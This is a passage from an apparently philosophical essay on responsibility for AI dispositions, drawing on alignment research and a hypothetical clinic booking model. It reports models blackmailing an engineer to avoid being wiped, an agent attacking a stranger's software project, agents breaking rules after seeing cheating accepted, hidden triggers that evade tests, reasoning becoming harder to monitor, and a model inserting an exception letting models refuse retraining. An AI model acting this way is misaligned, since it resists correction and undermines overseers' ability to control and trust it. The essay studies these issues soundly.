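Training on advice was much less like the test than the other training, since the model only advised the user, who had to act. It still worked as well as 28 times as much training on dilemmas like the test, and the model it produced did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

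Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can be more effective than showing it right actions. The same is plausible for people. A child who learns only to return wallets may keep a lost phone, while one who understands how the owner feels will probably return both. But the quality of the answers mattered too, so reasons as such may help less than carefully written ones. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no extra training.

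In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. With enough of both, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although most of the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. But that training was mainly about avoiding harm, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would protect a model from training that rewards cheating.

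Lindsey (2026), writing from the same company seven months later in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less hopeful. He writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who measured how some methods affected older models on particular tests. Mythos 5 presumably had this kind of training and still attacked a stranger's software project.

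Bad training can therefore affect a model's behavior more broadly than developers expect, and the effects of good training can be narrower than they hope. These findings come from different models and methods, so they may not reflect a general law. But a developer who knows about both can't reasonably assume a model will have only the dispositions the developer intended.

Kutasov and colleagues trace the blackmail mainly to a gap in Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4, which consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools. This had been enough for models that people mostly talked to. We can trace responsibility to this omission, since the developers could have added tools to the training. They could probably foresee that good conduct in conversation might not carry over to other work, though not that the model would resort to blackmail.

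### Noticing that a disposition has changed

The doctor's control over keeping her coldness depended on whether she was monitoring it in some way. A developer can start monitoring during training. Anthropic found the blackmail and several other problems through an alignment assessment it ran while training Claude 4. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company tracks signs of misalignment from step to step during reinforcement learning and uses them to decide whether to continue or modify the training. A developer that would change the training because of such signs has guidance control over keeping the disposition, even if the developer could not have foreseen that disposition.

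Some methods look inside the model instead of at its behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) explains how researchers found "persona vectors" in 2025. They instructed a model to be evil and, separately, to be kind, then calculated the difference between its activations in the two cases to get a direction inside the network that corresponds to the trait. They then found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's persona broadly, which can account for emergent misalignment. A developer could measure this shift at intervals during training and might notice a change before any test of behaviour revealed it.

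Such methods are becoming more important because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Tests of behaviour can also mislead. Training a model on cases like those in a test can improve its score without fixing the wider fault, which then becomes harder to detect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which some remedies for emergent misalignment produced models that passed standard tests but misbehaved when the context contained a particular trigger. Tests can make models look worse than they are, too. OpenAI found that models that often reason about how they are being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

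Like the doctor, a developer has control over keeping a bad disposition only if some remedy would work. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, editing a model's weights after fine-tuning left the disposition in place. But a developer can usually resort to the cruder remedy of not releasing the model. It can also withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, though not one whose weights it has published for anyone to copy.

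The clinic cannot usually inspect a model's activations, but it can read the list of cancelled appointments. If the manager sees that urgent ones were cancelled and keeps using the model because it saves money, she has guidance control over its continued use. If she never looks, she is more like the doctor who never wondered how her patients were coping.

### Setting the terms in advance

The clinic can best control the model before it starts work. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) discusses a research leader whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Approving every message would save her little work, but if she only looked for patterns every few weeks, she could miss harm that had already happened. The paper proposes that she set the agent's rules, limits and values in advance, and specify when it must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards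 she should inspect what it did and revise these terms.

This proposal develops the tracking condition. Baum and colleagues use a distinction between proximal reasons, which bear on an immediate action, and distal reasons, such as a person's longer-term plans and values. A self-driving car may respond perfectly to every reason to brake or change lanes and still fail to follow its owner's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, the booking model responded to the request for a slot but not to the clinic's purpose of treating those who need care most. A new receptionist would learn that purpose from her colleagues, and the manager could ask her whether she understood it. Baum and colleagues think that people must state distal reasons explicitly for an AI agent, because they can't rely on a conversation to correct its underlying dispositions.

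Deployers can use instructions to control whether a model acts on a disposition. An explicit instruction usually stopped Mythos 5's attack when information about the victim had not. But someone has to think of the instruction first, and the agents in Vaid's experiments often broke a clear rule after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted.

Baum and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure, and responsibility may lie in a different place for each. In a failure of specification, the manager never thought to protect urgent appointments. In a failure of translation, she tried to protect them, but the system turned her instructions into the wrong rule. In a failure of compliance, the model broke a correct rule, and the developer may bear more of the responsibility. In a failure of inspection, nobody checked the cancellations.

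### When nobody could have known

Suppose the developer tested the model thoroughly, the manager wrote sensible rules and read the records, and the model still cancelled the patient's heart check-up because of a tendency that nobody could reasonably have discovered. Then nobody meets the tracing condition for this tendency, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory implies that the model was not under meaningful human control. That may be a good reason not to use such a model, but the patient still has nobody to hold responsible. One can therefore object that the theory identifies responsibility gaps without closing them.

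Baum and colleagues reply that the person or organisation for whom an agent acts is strictly answerable for what it does. The manager owes the patient an explanation even if she was not at fault, because she could have taken precautions earlier. This seems right, since a decent manager would not tell the patient to take the matter up with the software. But the manager can owe an explanation for something she did not control, and the patient may still have nobody to blame.

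Strict answerability also depends on luck, a difficulty that Baum and colleagues discuss. Two clinics may use the same model with the same careful rules, and only one may have a patient whose check-up disappears. Khoury would say that the clinics' managers are equally blameworthy, or equally blameless, and he may be right, but only one of them owes a patient an explanation.

Real cases will seldom be this innocent, because developers now know that training can produce dispositions they didn't intend and might not detect. Someone who gives a poorly understood model the power to cancel medical appointments therefore takes a risk she can recognise, even if she can't predict what will go wrong. As in Timpe's comparison of the two jugglers, more care is needed when the possible harm is greater, even if the uncertainty is the same. If she ignores the risk, we can trace her responsibility to that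 decision, and she would be responsible for a harm of roughly the kind and seriousness she had reason to fear.

These answers remain difficult to turn into rules. Liu and Xu find no universally accepted definition of meaningful human control, and regard it as more a philosophy of control than a specific theory people can apply. They suggest matching human authority to risk, so that AI might handle routine data entry by itself but only assist with surgery. This could help the clinic, as long as it recognizes that booking appointments is not always low-risk.

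### Whether a model could shape itself

A model can already help cause its own dispositions. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote advice on ethical dilemmas and rewrote it to fit the constitution, and the researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on the result. But the researchers chose the task and the standard, and decided what to do with the text. Claude's part was rather like that of an employee who drafts a new code of conduct to her employer's specification. Claude would have had guidance control over forming its disposition only if its contribution had responded to reasons for and against having that disposition, it had foreseen the result, and the mechanism had been its own.

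AI agents have also worked more independently on training. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that such agents had found ways to reduce ten kinds of misalignment in small open models, but it did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. These agents were shaping other models' dispositions, so they were more like teachers than people trying to improve themselves.

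In *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, Lundqvist (2026) describes a case that he calls highly anecdotal. He asked Claude Opus 5.5 to help write training documents that would make a model accept correction even in extreme cases. Claude added an exception he had not requested, which allowed a model to decline to carry out a change it finds abhorrent. The trained model still never consented to objectionable retraining, though the same method had worked for other unusual beliefs.

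Claude may have been protecting a disposition that it shared, or it may have copied a familiar phrase. When Lundqvist pressed it, Claude gave roughly the second explanation. One case is not enough to tell which is right. To find out, one would have to repeat the request many times and check whether such exceptions appeared more often in documents about retraining than in other documents. If they did, people who let models write training data would be giving them some influence over which dispositions survive, whether or not that influence amounted to guidance control.

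The blackmail test gives a plainer example of models trying to keep their dispositions. Some models argued that being wiped would prevent them from pursuing their goal, and threatened Kyle to stop the wipe. After training on the advice, a model in the same situation considered several options and accepted the decision. Either choice affected whether the model would survive unchanged, but only the model that accepted the decision gave proper weight to Kyle's interests and the company's right to decide.

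A model could also help to keep or remove a disposition by legitimate means. It might notice in its records that it had cancelled urgent appointments, report this to the developer and ask for retraining. It could not change its own weights, just as the doctor could not restore her own feelings, but she would still have exercised control by accepting the coaching. However, a bad disposition may distort the model's view of the evidence, as it seems to have done when Mythos 5 argued that its victim was not real.

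Ownership would be a further obstacle. Kutasov and colleagues found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, which suggests that training had not led them to identify fully with the character it described. Even without this difference, ownership would depend, for Fischer and Ravizza, on how a model came to regard itself as a fair target of blame. If developers simply trained it on documents that said so, its belief would be much like one a manipulator had implanted. If it reached the belief from a record of what it had done to patients and how they had responded, it would be closer to the child who left the garden gate open.
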